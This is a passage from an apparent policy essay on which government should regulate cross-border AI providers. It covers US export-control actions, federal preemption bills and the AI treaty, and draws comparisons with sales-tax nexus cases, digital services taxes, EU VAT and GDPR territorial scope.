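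The order's legal basis was doubtful. American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether that idea covers a remote user of a chatbot, since the answers the order was meant to control do not exist until someone asks for them. The government could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for them.

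The order also undermines the promise of rules known in advance. Earlier the same month, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government and, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, argued that the order against Anthropic had turned this voluntary system into licensing in practice. Writers at Just Security could not see why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation about its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. The models returned on 1 July.

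An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said that buyers abroad would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it. European officials were already worried about this kind of dependence. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the Commission had proposed grading cloud services by how free they are of foreign control. The top grade would require safeguards against interference by non-EU governments. Morrison Foerster expects the grades to affect access to public-sector contracts.

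### Remote access to American chips

American export controls can also apply to AI companies that have no American operations. A ban on selling advanced AI chips to a company's home country does not stop the company from renting them in a data centre abroad and using them remotely. In November 2026 an American rule extended the controls to this kind of remote access by Chinese companies.

Suppose a Chinese company rents such chips in Malaysia to serve customers in Brazil. The American rule affects its service because the chips contain American technology, even though the company, the data centre and the customers are all outside the United States. The American government, which objects to the reach of European law, therefore does not apply the home-country principle consistently. Its own reach also depends on an industry that few other countries could use in the same way.

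### Victims with no vote in the provider's country

Home rule leaves the people of B dependent on a government they did not elect. Suppose a safety test would cost P $10 million a year and prevent $40 million of harm, $2 million of it in A. The test is worth having, but if A's government considers only the effects on its own people, it will weigh a $10 million cost to a local company against a $2 million benefit and not require the test. Goldsmith and Sykes warn of the reverse problem, that the victims' government may regulate too heavily because it ignores the benefits to people elsewhere.

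Supporters of home rule can reply that A's own people also use P's chatbot, so a government that protects them will usually protect foreigners as well. This is a good answer for faults that appear everywhere, such as giving instructions for making a poison, but a much weaker one for faults that appear mainly abroad. For example, if the chatbot responds well to suicidal users in English but badly in Portuguese, A's voters may never hear about it.

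If A has no safety law, the home-country rule gives B's people no legal protection beyond what P chooses to offer. EU countries address this by agreeing on minimum rules before they defer to the home country's law, and by letting B step in when A fails to act. The EU also has a safeguard against companies that choose their home to escape another country's law, but it applies only to companies that direct all or most of their activity to that other country. A chatbot company with customers in every member state would rarely meet that condition.

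The risk that A will cut foreigners off is a weaker objection to home rule than it may seem. A could have ordered P to stop even if B had written every safety rule that P followed, because P's staff and computers were on A's territory. B can reduce the risk of being cut off by using several suppliers or running models within its borders, whichever country makes the safety rules.

Deference is easier to arrange when it works in both directions, as when France and the Czech Republic each give up some control over the other's websites. Few countries have a leading AI company, so most would give up control over foreign providers without gaining any freedom for their own. Such a country could still propose to defer to A if A adopts agreed minimum rules and shares its inspectors' findings, but it would have little to offer in return except access to its market.

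## The view that one national or international rule should replace local ones

The third view is that everyone who uses a model should share one rule-maker. Within a country, a national law would replace state laws. Between countries, it would take a treaty or something close to one. Under either of the first two views, a government that many users did not elect writes their AI rules. If the users' countries decide, the ones with large markets have most of the say, and if the providers' countries decide, the few with leading laboratories do.

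The argument starts from the fact that P sells the same model everywhere. Part of the cost of obeying a law is the same however many customers P has in the place that passed it, because lawyers must read the law and engineers must write the documents it requires. If all fifty American states passed AI laws and each cost $1 million a year to follow, compliance would cost $50 million a year. A company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $20 million in revenue could not afford to serve the whole country.

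A national law would also protect people whose own state has done nothing. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, made this argument in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They wrote that the most advanced systems are built in one state and used in all fifty, and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough".

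Supporters of a single national rule object that the home-country view would let California's legislature regulate most of the leading American models, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters there. Nearly nine in ten Americans live in other states and have no vote in California. The users'-state view would have much the same result, because California is also the largest state market. Only a national law gives Texans a vote on the rules, although it also stops Californians from setting stricter rules than the rest of the country wants.

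### How much the patchwork costs

The best-known figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. Its chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which he expects because AI would spread faster without the state laws. More than nine-tenths of the estimate therefore depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much those laws slow adoption.

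CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The number of laws matters less than whether they conflict. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, California gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A developer that always meets the shortest deadline satisfies all three states, and its only added burden is paperwork. The burden is much greater when one state requires what another forbids, or when a state requires changes to the training itself.

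### The executive order and the task force

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. In 2025 Congress came close to trying it with a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), in which he criticized "50 different regulatory regimes" and state laws that reach beyond state borders.

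The order told the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as the law allows, to deny states that have them part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies were to consider giving grants only to states that had no such law or that signed a binding promise not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

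An executive order cannot displace state law on its own. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law, but an executive order is mainly an instruction to federal officials. It can override a state only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power, and Congress has passed no general AI law that does. The order partly acknowledges this by asking the president's advisers to draft a preempting statute, which was to leave in place state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, made the same objection within days.

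The order asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deception. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act, which targeted discrimination by algorithms, wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement sets out how an agency reads a statute, and courts are free to read it differently.

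States have kept legislating. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although CCIA had asked him to veto it. But Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Only Congress can settle the matter by statute. On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would impose federal safety duties in exchange for a three-year bar on some state laws. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, pay licensed outside auditors to check it, and report serious incidents. Violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

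In July the two sponsors moved the part on the most powerful models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. In November Trahan announced a further change. The table compares these proposals with the ban the Senate rejected.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | State laws it would spare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, for ten years (later cut to five) | Laws that help AI spread |
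| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years | General laws, common-law remedies, rules on use and deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date | General laws, rules for deployers and users, protection of minors, the states' own use of AI |
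| FRONTIER Act as Trahan described it in November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Laws more protective than the federal one |

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the June draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft's weak point was the line between development and deployment. A state order that chatbots refuse requests for drug doses regulates deployment if the provider can comply by adding a filter, but looks more like a rule about development if the provider has to retrain the model. The Future of Privacy Forum expected that regulators and courts would have to draw the line law by law.

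The FRONTIER Act (text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) avoids some of this by naming the subjects that states may not regulate. It applies to any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a sufficiently large model, so it would probably cover a foreign provider with American customers and no American office. The rule would be national, but states would help enforce it. A state attorney general could sue a developer unless the federal government had already sued over the same violation, but neither could seize anything from a company that keeps all its money abroad.

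A single national rule-maker can also misuse its power, as critics thought the Commerce Department did in June when its export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but an initial order would lapse after 45 days, and a longer one would need a written finding that a court could review. The bill would bar the government from using any other federal power on that ground, but an administration could still try to use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as espionage.

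### States as a backstop

Opponents of preemption point to Congress's record. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Meanwhile, California, New York and Illinois had written safety rules for the most powerful models, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft closely followed them. If Congress had barred state AI laws in 2025, it would have had much less to draw on. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor of state protection into a federal ceiling, leaving state lawmakers unable to deal with new harms.

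Some supporters of a federal law agree with him about preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of advanced AI, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it preempted so much. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, welcomed the narrower July bill but still objected to its preemption clause.

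Trahan's November proposal of "floor preemption" answers these critics by giving every American at least the federal protection and letting states add to it. Protection would depend less on where people live, but companies would still bear most of the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules. New York, for example, could keep its 72-hour deadline even if Congress set a looser one, such as 15 days. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law that is stricter on audits but looser on reporting counts as more protective. The full text of the new version was not public when Trahan announced it.

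The November midterm elections strengthened her side. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs unless it passes within weeks. They will also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

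The administration has instead relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls to follow by 31 January 2027. These commitments do not displace any state's law, and because all six companies are American, they do not bring foreign providers under the same rules.

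### A treaty on AI

No world legislature can preempt national laws, so a single international rule depends on countries agreeing to it. The first binding AI treaty opened for signature is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It was drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the EU were among those that signed on the first day, 5 September 2024, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in 2025. Signatories must also ratify the treaty before they are bound to carry it out. It takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council members.

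Countries that ratify the treaty must make sure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must require risk assessments, give people a way to complain about serious harm, and ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Countries must also address the risks that private companies such as P create, but can choose between applying the treaty's own duties to them and taking other measures. They may exempt work that protects their national security.

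The convention sets no tests that a model must pass and no rule for deciding which country regulates a provider. If countries A and B both ratified it, P would still have to follow two sets of laws, though those laws might become more similar.

### Accepting another country's tests

Mutual recognition requires less of governments than a shared law does. In the weaker form, B keeps its own rules but accepts a certificate from a laboratory in A that has tested P's model against B's rules. P avoids a second round of tests but still has to meet B's standards. In the stronger form, B accepts that A's rules are good enough, and P has to follow only A's. This is close to the home-country view, except that B has checked A's rules first and can withdraw its recognition.

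The EU's AI Act already allows the weaker form for high-risk systems. Testing bodies outside the EU may check these systems against the European rules if the EU has made an agreement with their country. Such agreements can take a long time. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to work towards accepting each other's inspections of drug factories, but American regulators did not recognise the inspectorates of every EU country until 2019.

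*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) drew on aviation to propose a more ambitious system, in which an international organisation would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each government enforced agreed minimum standards on its own developers, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. P would answer to A's inspectors, who have the legal power to enter P's laboratory, and B would trust them because outsiders had audited A. A would also have a reason to regulate, since its companies would otherwise lose their foreign customers. But keeping an uncertified chatbot out of a country is harder than turning away an aircraft, because users can reach it through a VPN.

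AI testing is also less settled than factory inspection. An inspector can return to the same production line, but P may change its model a week after the test. The result can also depend on the language of the questions and on which safeguards P had switched on. B would need to know these details to trust A's certificate, but P may consider them trade secrets. A's government may also not want to share them if the test showed that the model could help someone build a weapon.

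The governments that would have to agree also want different things. Countries with leading AI companies have the most to lose from common limits. A worldwide deal on taxing digital companies has stalled even though it was only about dividing money, and AI safety rules also affect free speech and military advantage. The June draft of the Great American AI Act proposed cooperation with "like-minded governments" on technical standards for AI. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would exclude China from that cooperation unless the US Trade Representative certified that China was complying with world trade rules. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, so a standard that excludes China would not bind the makers of much of the AI that people use without a provider's permission.

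## Is physical presence needed? What tax law decided

For about sixty years, governments have argued over whether a business can have legal obligations in a place where it has customers but no premises. Most of the argument has been about tax, and it includes all three views. The customer's location now usually determines which government can tax a sale, but a company's home country still has the strongest claim to tax its profits. Governments have tried to agree on one international rule for the largest companies, so far without success.

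### Two mail-order cases

An American state that taxes sales in its shops usually also charges a "use tax" on goods that residents buy elsewhere and bring home. Few buyers report what they owe, so states want the seller to collect the tax. The court cases were about whether a state could make a distant company collect it. They are a closer parallel to AI safety law than most tax disputes because the state was giving the seller a task, while the seller's customers bore the tax.

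Illinois required National Bellas Hess, a Missouri clothing company that mailed catalogues across the country, to collect tax on its sales to customers there. The company had no shop, staff, property or telephone listing in Illinois, but it sold $2.17 million of goods there in about 15 months. In *National Bellas Hess, Inc. v. Department of Revenue* (1967), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state could not impose this duty on a seller that reached its customers there only by mail or public delivery companies. If Illinois could make the company collect, so could the more than 2,300 localities that had their own sales taxes in 1965, each with its own rates, exemptions and record-keeping rules.

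Justice Abe Fortas dissented, joined by two colleagues. He pointed out that the company solicited orders in Illinois regularly and on a large scale, and that its sales on credit depended on the state's banks. Local shops had to charge their customers the tax, so exempting the company put the shops at a disadvantage. Fortas would have exempted only sellers whose business in the state was occasional or minor, which is close to the rule the Court adopted 51 years later.

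The question came up again when North Dakota sued Quill, a company that sold nearly $1 million of office supplies a year to about 3,000 customers in the state. Quill had no employees there and almost no property. In *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court separated two constitutional limits that the earlier judgment had not distinguished.

Due process requires fairness to the company, above all fair warning that it might come under the state's power. All nine justices agreed that due process does not require physical presence. Quill had deliberately directed its business at North Dakotans, and sending them many catalogues gave it as much warning as sending travelling salesmen would have.

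Under the Commerce Clause, which concerns the effect of state laws on the national economy, the Court kept the presence rule. North Dakota's law covered anyone who advertised in the state three times in a year. A magazine that printed a subscription card in three issues would have had to collect the tax, and more than 6,000 other taxing authorities might have demanded the same. The majority admitted that the rule looked artificial at its edges, but said it was clear and that the mail-order industry had grown up relying on it. Congress could change the rule because it may let states burden interstate commerce, although it cannot authorise a violation of due process.

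Quill had also licensed software to some customers to let them check its stock and place orders. North Dakota conceded that a few floppy disks were a "slender thread" on which to base a link with the state, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the link was not substantial. As people began to buy through apps, states tried the argument again. In 2017 Massachusetts treated a large online seller's apps and cookies on residents' devices as a physical presence in the state. If the presence rule had survived, P's lawyers might now be arguing over whether a chatbot app on a phone counts as a physical presence.

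### Why the Court gave up the presence rule

In *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018), the Court overruled both decisions. South Dakota, which has no personal income tax and depends heavily on its sales tax, estimated that it was losing $48 million to $58 million a year on sales by out-of-state companies. In 2016 it passed a law that openly contradicted *Quill*, then sued Wayfair, Overstock and Newegg, three large online retailers, to bring the question back to the Supreme Court.

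Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for a majority of five, thought physical presence was a poor measure of the burden on a company. A small firm with one salesman in every state had to collect tax in all of them, while a web retailer with billions of dollars in sales could collect in only a few. The rule also distorted competition, since people could avoid the tax by buying from a company with no local presence, and Wayfair had advertised this as a benefit. It also discouraged companies from opening warehouses or shops where they would have been useful.

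Kennedy compared two furniture sellers near the South Dakota border. One keeps a few items in a small warehouse just inside the state. The other has a major warehouse just across the border in Nebraska and a website with a virtual showroom that any South Dakotan can visit. Under *Quill*, only the first had to collect tax on its sales. He concluded that a company has a substantial nexus with a state when it takes advantage of the privilege of doing business there, whether or not it has an office.

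The four dissenters agreed that *Bellas Hess* was wrong but thought Congress should correct it. Chief Justice John Roberts warned that more than 10,000 authorities now taxed sales, under rules that small sellers would struggle to follow. Illinois, for example, taxed Snickers as candy and Twix as food because Twix contains flour. Congress had not changed the rule in the 26 years since *Quill*. The Senate passed a bill to do so in 2013 by 69 votes to 27, but the House never voted on it. Kennedy replied that the Court should not leave Congress to fix the Court's own mistake.

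The majority did not approve every possible law on remote sellers. It relied on several features that limited the burden of South Dakota's:

- The law applied only to sellers with more than $100,000 of sales in the state in a year, or at least 200 separate transactions.
- Nobody owed tax for sales made before the courts had settled whether the law was valid.
- South Dakota had joined more than 20 other states in an agreement to simplify sales tax. Sellers could register for all of them at once and deal with one authority in each. The states used common definitions and paid for software, and a seller that used the software was not liable for its mistakes.

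Kennedy did not say a state must have all of these. He sent the case back to South Dakota's courts to consider any remaining objections, and the companies settled. Every state with a general sales tax has since made remote sellers collect it. Many copied the $100,000 threshold, while California and Texas chose $500,000. South Dakota dropped the transaction count in 2023.

*Wayfair* was a tax case, and a state's safety law may burden interstate commerce in other ways. But an article in the specialist journal *Tax Notes* argues that Kennedy's reasoning will change the law well beyond the presence test. It would at least be hard now to argue that P is exempt from a state's AI law merely because it has no office there. That argument has been weak under due process since *Quill*.

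### Profits, and the office that a website does not have

Presence still matters for taxes on profits. Under most tax treaties, country B may tax the business profits of a company from country A only if that company has a permanent establishment in B. A permanent establishment is a fixed place of business, such as a branch or factory, or an agent who regularly makes contracts there for the company. Even then, B may tax only the profits that come from the establishment.

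Most governments follow the model treaty of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries. According to its commentary, a website cannot be a permanent establishment because it has no physical location, but a server can be one if the company controls it and carries on an essential part of its business there. P could therefore earn millions from subscribers in B without owing tax on its profits there, but could lose that protection if it installed its own servers in B to make the chatbot respond faster.

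The United Nations model tax treaty, which gives poorer countries more taxing rights, also treats a company as having a taxable presence in a country if its staff perform services there for more than 183 days in a year. That test doesn't cover a chatbot run from abroad, because no staff work in the country. The tax news site RegFollower reports that a group under the UN's tax committee is examining whether the treaty deals adequately with services that involve AI.

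India tried to replace the office requirement with an economic test. Since April 2022, a foreign company has had a "significant economic presence" in India if it receives more than 20 million rupees a year (a little over $200,000) from transactions with people there, or if it regularly solicits business from, or interacts with, at least 300,000 users there. However, Indian law lets a company rely on a tax treaty wherever the treaty is more favourable, and India's treaty with the United States still requires a permanent establishment. The test remains in Indian law in 2026, but it mainly affects companies from countries that have no treaty with India.

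### Digital services taxes and American retaliation

The treaties generally cover only taxes on income, so other governments have avoided them by taxing revenue. Since 2019, France has charged 3% on revenue from online advertising, marketplaces and the sale of users' data. Companies pay it only if their revenue from these services is at least €750 million worldwide and €25 million in France. Britain has charged 2% on the revenue of search engines, social media and online marketplaces since 2020.

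These taxes are crude because they ignore costs. A 3% tax on revenue takes 30% of the profit of a company with a 10% margin, and a company losing money still has to pay. Chatbot subscriptions mostly fall outside the French tax, but a provider that showed advertisements to its free users could owe it.

The United States regards these taxes as an attack on American companies, and two countries have given way. In June 2024 Canada enacted a 3% tax that applied to revenue back to 2022. Trump broke off trade talks over it on 27 June 2025, and two days later, the day before the first payments were due, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax. India abolished a 2% levy on foreign e-commerce companies in August 2024 and its 6% levy on online advertising in April 2025, while it was trying to avoid new American tariffs.

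On 26 June 2026, Trump threatened an immediate "100% TARIFF on any and all Goods" from any country that imposed a digital services tax on American companies (Binkley, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*). The tariff would override existing trade deals. The EU had ratified its trade deal with the United States only the day before, and Brussels did not back down (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*).

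More than a dozen countries already had digital services taxes, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). The threat's legal basis was uncertain. The Supreme Court had struck down Trump's country-by-country tariffs in February, and the law he used to replace them allows tariffs for only 150 days. Section 301, the trade law he has used against European digital rules, requires an investigation first. But Canada gave way before any tariff over its tax took effect, so a threat can work even if its legal basis is doubtful.

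### Amount A, the single rule that stalled

The OECD's answer to these separate taxes was Amount A, part of a plan that more than 130 governments agreed to in October 2021. It would have let customers' countries tax a share of the profits of companies with worldwide revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10%, whether or not those companies had an office there. That share was a quarter of the profit above the 10% margin, divided among the countries in proportion to sales. A country would qualify if the company had at least €1 million in revenue there, or €250,000 if the country's economy was small.

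Suppose P had revenue of €30 billion and profits of €9 billion. The first €3 billion of profit, 10% of revenue, would stay under the old rules. A quarter of the remaining €6 billion is €1.5 billion. If 4% of P's sales were in country B, B could tax 4% of that €1.5 billion, or €60 million, and P would get relief at home so that it did not pay tax twice on the same profit.

By June 2024 only one government still objected to adopting the treaty's text. But the treaty could not take effect until countries that were home to most of the companies concerned ratified it, and in practice those had to include the United States. In January 2025 Trump declared that the OECD's tax deal had no force in the United States unless Congress enacted it, and no country has been able to apply Amount A.

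Governments are still discussing the issue. According to EY's *OECD releases 'Secretary-General Tax Report'* (2026), members of the OECD's negotiating forum want to return to the subject to avoid a patchwork of national taxes, but the April report set no timetable. In May the finance ministers of the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, asked only for a "shared understanding of challenges" by the end of the year (Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End*, 2026). On 30 October, five years after the agreement, the OECD said that countries had asked it to draw up a plan for continuing the work (Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*).

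The UN is negotiating an alternative. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes a framework convention, meant to give developing countries more say, with a separate protocol on taxing cross-border services, including digital ones. Negotiators are due to finish in 2027. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, so the UN treaty may have the same gap as Amount A.

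### One registration for European VAT

The EU has had much more success with value added tax (VAT), a tax on consumption that the seller adds to the price. Since 2003, a company outside the EU that sells electronic services to European consumers has had to charge VAT at the rate of the customer's country. The company does not need an office in the EU, and if it uses the EU's simplified scheme, it does not need to appoint a tax representative either.

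P would register online with the tax authority of one member state, for example Ireland. It would work out where each customer lives from two pieces of evidence that agree, such as a billing address, an IP address or bank location. Every three months it would send Ireland one return and one payment, and Ireland would pass each country its share. If P had 1,000 subscribers in Hungary and 2,000 in Luxembourg, all paying €20 a month before tax, it would owe €16,200 a quarter for Hungary (27% of €60,000) and €20,400 for Luxembourg (17% of €120,000), so it would send Ireland €36,600.

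Sometimes a company that is easier to reach handles the tax instead of P. An EU business that buys P's service normally reports the VAT itself. If P sells subscriptions through an app store, the law usually treats the app store as the seller.

The EU's three VAT schemes of this kind collected more than €33 billion in 2024, mostly from sellers inside the EU and from imported goods. Foreign companies have good reasons to join. Their customers pay the tax, software does most of the calculation, and a company that ignores the rule may face problems if it later wants to open a European office. Fear of foreign courts is probably a minor reason, because courts have traditionally refused to collect other countries' taxes. A small seller with no plans in Europe can therefore often ignore the rule without consequences, and nobody knows how many do.

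The scheme also gives small sellers less relief than South Dakota does. A company based in one EU country may apply its home VAT rules until its sales to consumers in other member states reach €10,000 a year, but a company outside the EU owes VAT from its first sale. A developer in Brazil with three subscribers in Spain must therefore register, though the tax may be too small to justify the time spent registering.

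### How many subscribers make a presence

At $20 a month, one subscriber brings in $240 a year. With 416 subscribers in South Dakota, P would have $99,840 in annual sales there, below the $100,000 threshold. A 417th subscriber would bring sales to $100,080, and P would have to collect the tax. The table applies the same price, in dollars or euros, to other rules.

| Rule | What triggers it | Subscribers needed | Would a million free users be enough? |
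| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU VAT, seller outside the EU | Any sale to a consumer | 1 | No |
| South Dakota's transaction count, until 2023 | 200 separate transactions a year | 17 if P bills monthly, 200 if it bills yearly | No |
| South Dakota's sales threshold | More than $100,000 a year | 417 | No |
| India's significant economic presence | More than 20 million rupees a year, or 300,000 users | Roughly 900 | Yes |
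| Amount A, never in force | €1 million a year in the country, for the largest companies only | 4,167 | No |

The transaction count was designed for one kind of business and can work badly for another. Two hundred furniture orders might be worth $100,000, but 17 people who each pay for a chatbot monthly make 204 payments a year, worth $4,080. If each payment counts as a transaction, the old rule would have applied to P at a small fraction of the sales the Court had in mind.

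A million free users bring in no revenue, so under most of these rules P would owe nothing for them. That makes sense for a tax on sales, because there are no sales to tax. Italy's tax authority, however, has claimed VAT from Meta, X and LinkedIn on the theory that users provide their data in exchange for free accounts, which the companies dispute. Ignoring free users would make much less sense in a safety rule, because they can receive dangerous advice as easily as paying users. Among these rules, only India's counts users as well as money, and it would apply to P even if none of them paid.

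### From sales tax to safety duties

The tax cases support the view that regular business with people in a place is enough of a link to regulate a company that has no office there. South Dakota's exemption for small sellers also addresses the objection that a start-up would have to obey every law in the world. A suitable threshold depends on the cost of compliance. A company with $100,000 of local sales can afford tax software but not a $2 million safety test. Some AI statutes set size thresholds based on revenue or the computing power used in training.

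Applying rules retroactively would be a bigger problem for AI than it was for sales tax. A seller that learns of a tax late can pay what it owes with interest, but a provider that learns of a new rule on training data after training a model may have to train it again.

A single filing point could also work for AI. P could send an incident report to one authority, which would pass it to all the others, much as Ireland passes on VAT. The states or countries involved would have to agree on what a report contains, but not on penalties or how strict to be. EU countries share one VAT return even though their rates differ by ten percentage points.

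Taxes are easier to share out than safety duties because governments can divide money. American states may tax interstate business only if, among other conditions, the tax is fairly apportioned, so that each state taxes no more than its share. P can charge 4.2% on its sales in South Dakota, which comes to $4,203 on sales of $100,080, and 5.5% on its sales in Nebraska. Complying with one state's rate doesn't make it harder to comply with the other's. But if South Dakota required a safety test, P would have to run the whole test even if only 0.4% of its customers lived there, because all its users share one model.

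Governments could split the cost of a test, though not the test itself. If several countries accepted the same $2 million audit, each could be responsible for a share of the bill proportional to P's local sales, so a country with 4% of the sales would be responsible for $80,000. They would still have to agree on what the auditor should look for and which results should stop a release. Tax authorities never had to settle such a question, because VAT rates don't determine what Hungarians or Luxembourgers can buy.

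## Must the provider aim at the place? What data-protection law decided

Under tax law, a company's obligations in a place depend mostly on how much it sells there. Under European data-protection law, they depend on whether the company meant to serve people in Europe or kept track of what they did there. A company can therefore have duties in Europe without having any customers there, or have a few European customers and no duties. Lawmakers adopted these tests after an older one, based on where the computers were, no longer worked.

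### From equipment to advertising sales

In 1995 the EU adopted the Data Protection Directive, which each member state turned into national law. If a company had no establishment in the EU, the Directive applied mainly when the company used "equipment" in a member state to process personal data. Personal data is information about an identifiable person, and processing is almost anything done with it, such as collecting, storing or consulting it. Equipment used only to pass data through the EU did not count.

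This test suited a foreign company that rented a computer centre in Lyon, but it did not suit websites. If an American site left a cookie, a small file that lets it recognise a returning visitor, on a computer in Lyon, Europe's privacy authorities considered the site to be using equipment in France. On that reading, European law could apply to almost any website that used cookies if a European happened to open it. Yet a company that put nothing on its visitors' machines might escape the law even if it served only Europeans. In 2010 the authorities' joint advisory group suggested asking whether a company targeted people in the EU.

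The Court of Justice did not answer the equipment question in *Google Spain* (2014). Mario Costeja González had complained that a search for his name led to two newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to recover social security debts. The Spanish privacy authority told Google to remove the links. Google argued that Spanish law did not apply to the search engine because the American parent company ran it and the Spanish subsidiary only sold advertising. A Spanish court asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether a search engine uses equipment in Spain when its crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, visit Spanish servers.

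The Court of Justice did not need to answer, because the Directive also applied to processing "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in a member state. The Court treated the search engine and its advertising as inseparable, because advertising made the search engine profitable and the search engine gave the advertisements their audience. The subsidiary's sale of advertising was enough to bring its parent's search index under Spanish law, although the subsidiary did not run the index.

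The GDPR kept this rule in Article 3(1). If P opened an office in Madrid to sell chatbot subscriptions, the GDPR would probably apply to the personal data P uses to run the chatbot, even if every engineer stayed in country A.

### Offering a service and monitoring behaviour

For companies with no establishment in the EU, the GDPR dropped the equipment test. Since May 2018, Article 3(2) has applied the regulation to such a company when it processes personal data about people who are in the EU and the processing is "related to" one of two activities:

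- offering goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not they have to pay
- monitoring their behaviour, as far as that behaviour takes place in the EU

Under EU data-protection law, a company offers a service to people in the EU only if it targets them. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, listed the signs of targeting in its *Guidelines 3/2018*, completed in 2019. They include naming a member state in the offer, advertising there, quoting prices in euros, using a local language or a web address ending in .de, delivering to European addresses, and mentioning European customers. One sign may not be enough, so authorities have to weigh them together.

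The Board illustrated the test with invented cases. A Turkish website that prints family photo albums is clearly targeting people in the EU, because it takes payment in euros, is available in French, Dutch and German as well as English, and delivers only to France, Germany and the Benelux countries. A university in Zurich accepts applications from anyone who knows German and English well enough, but it charges in Swiss francs and does not advertise to students in the EU. The GDPR does not apply to its selection of students on this ground, even though some applicants will be German. The GDPR also does not apply when an American on holiday in the EU uses a news app that its maker directs only at the American market.

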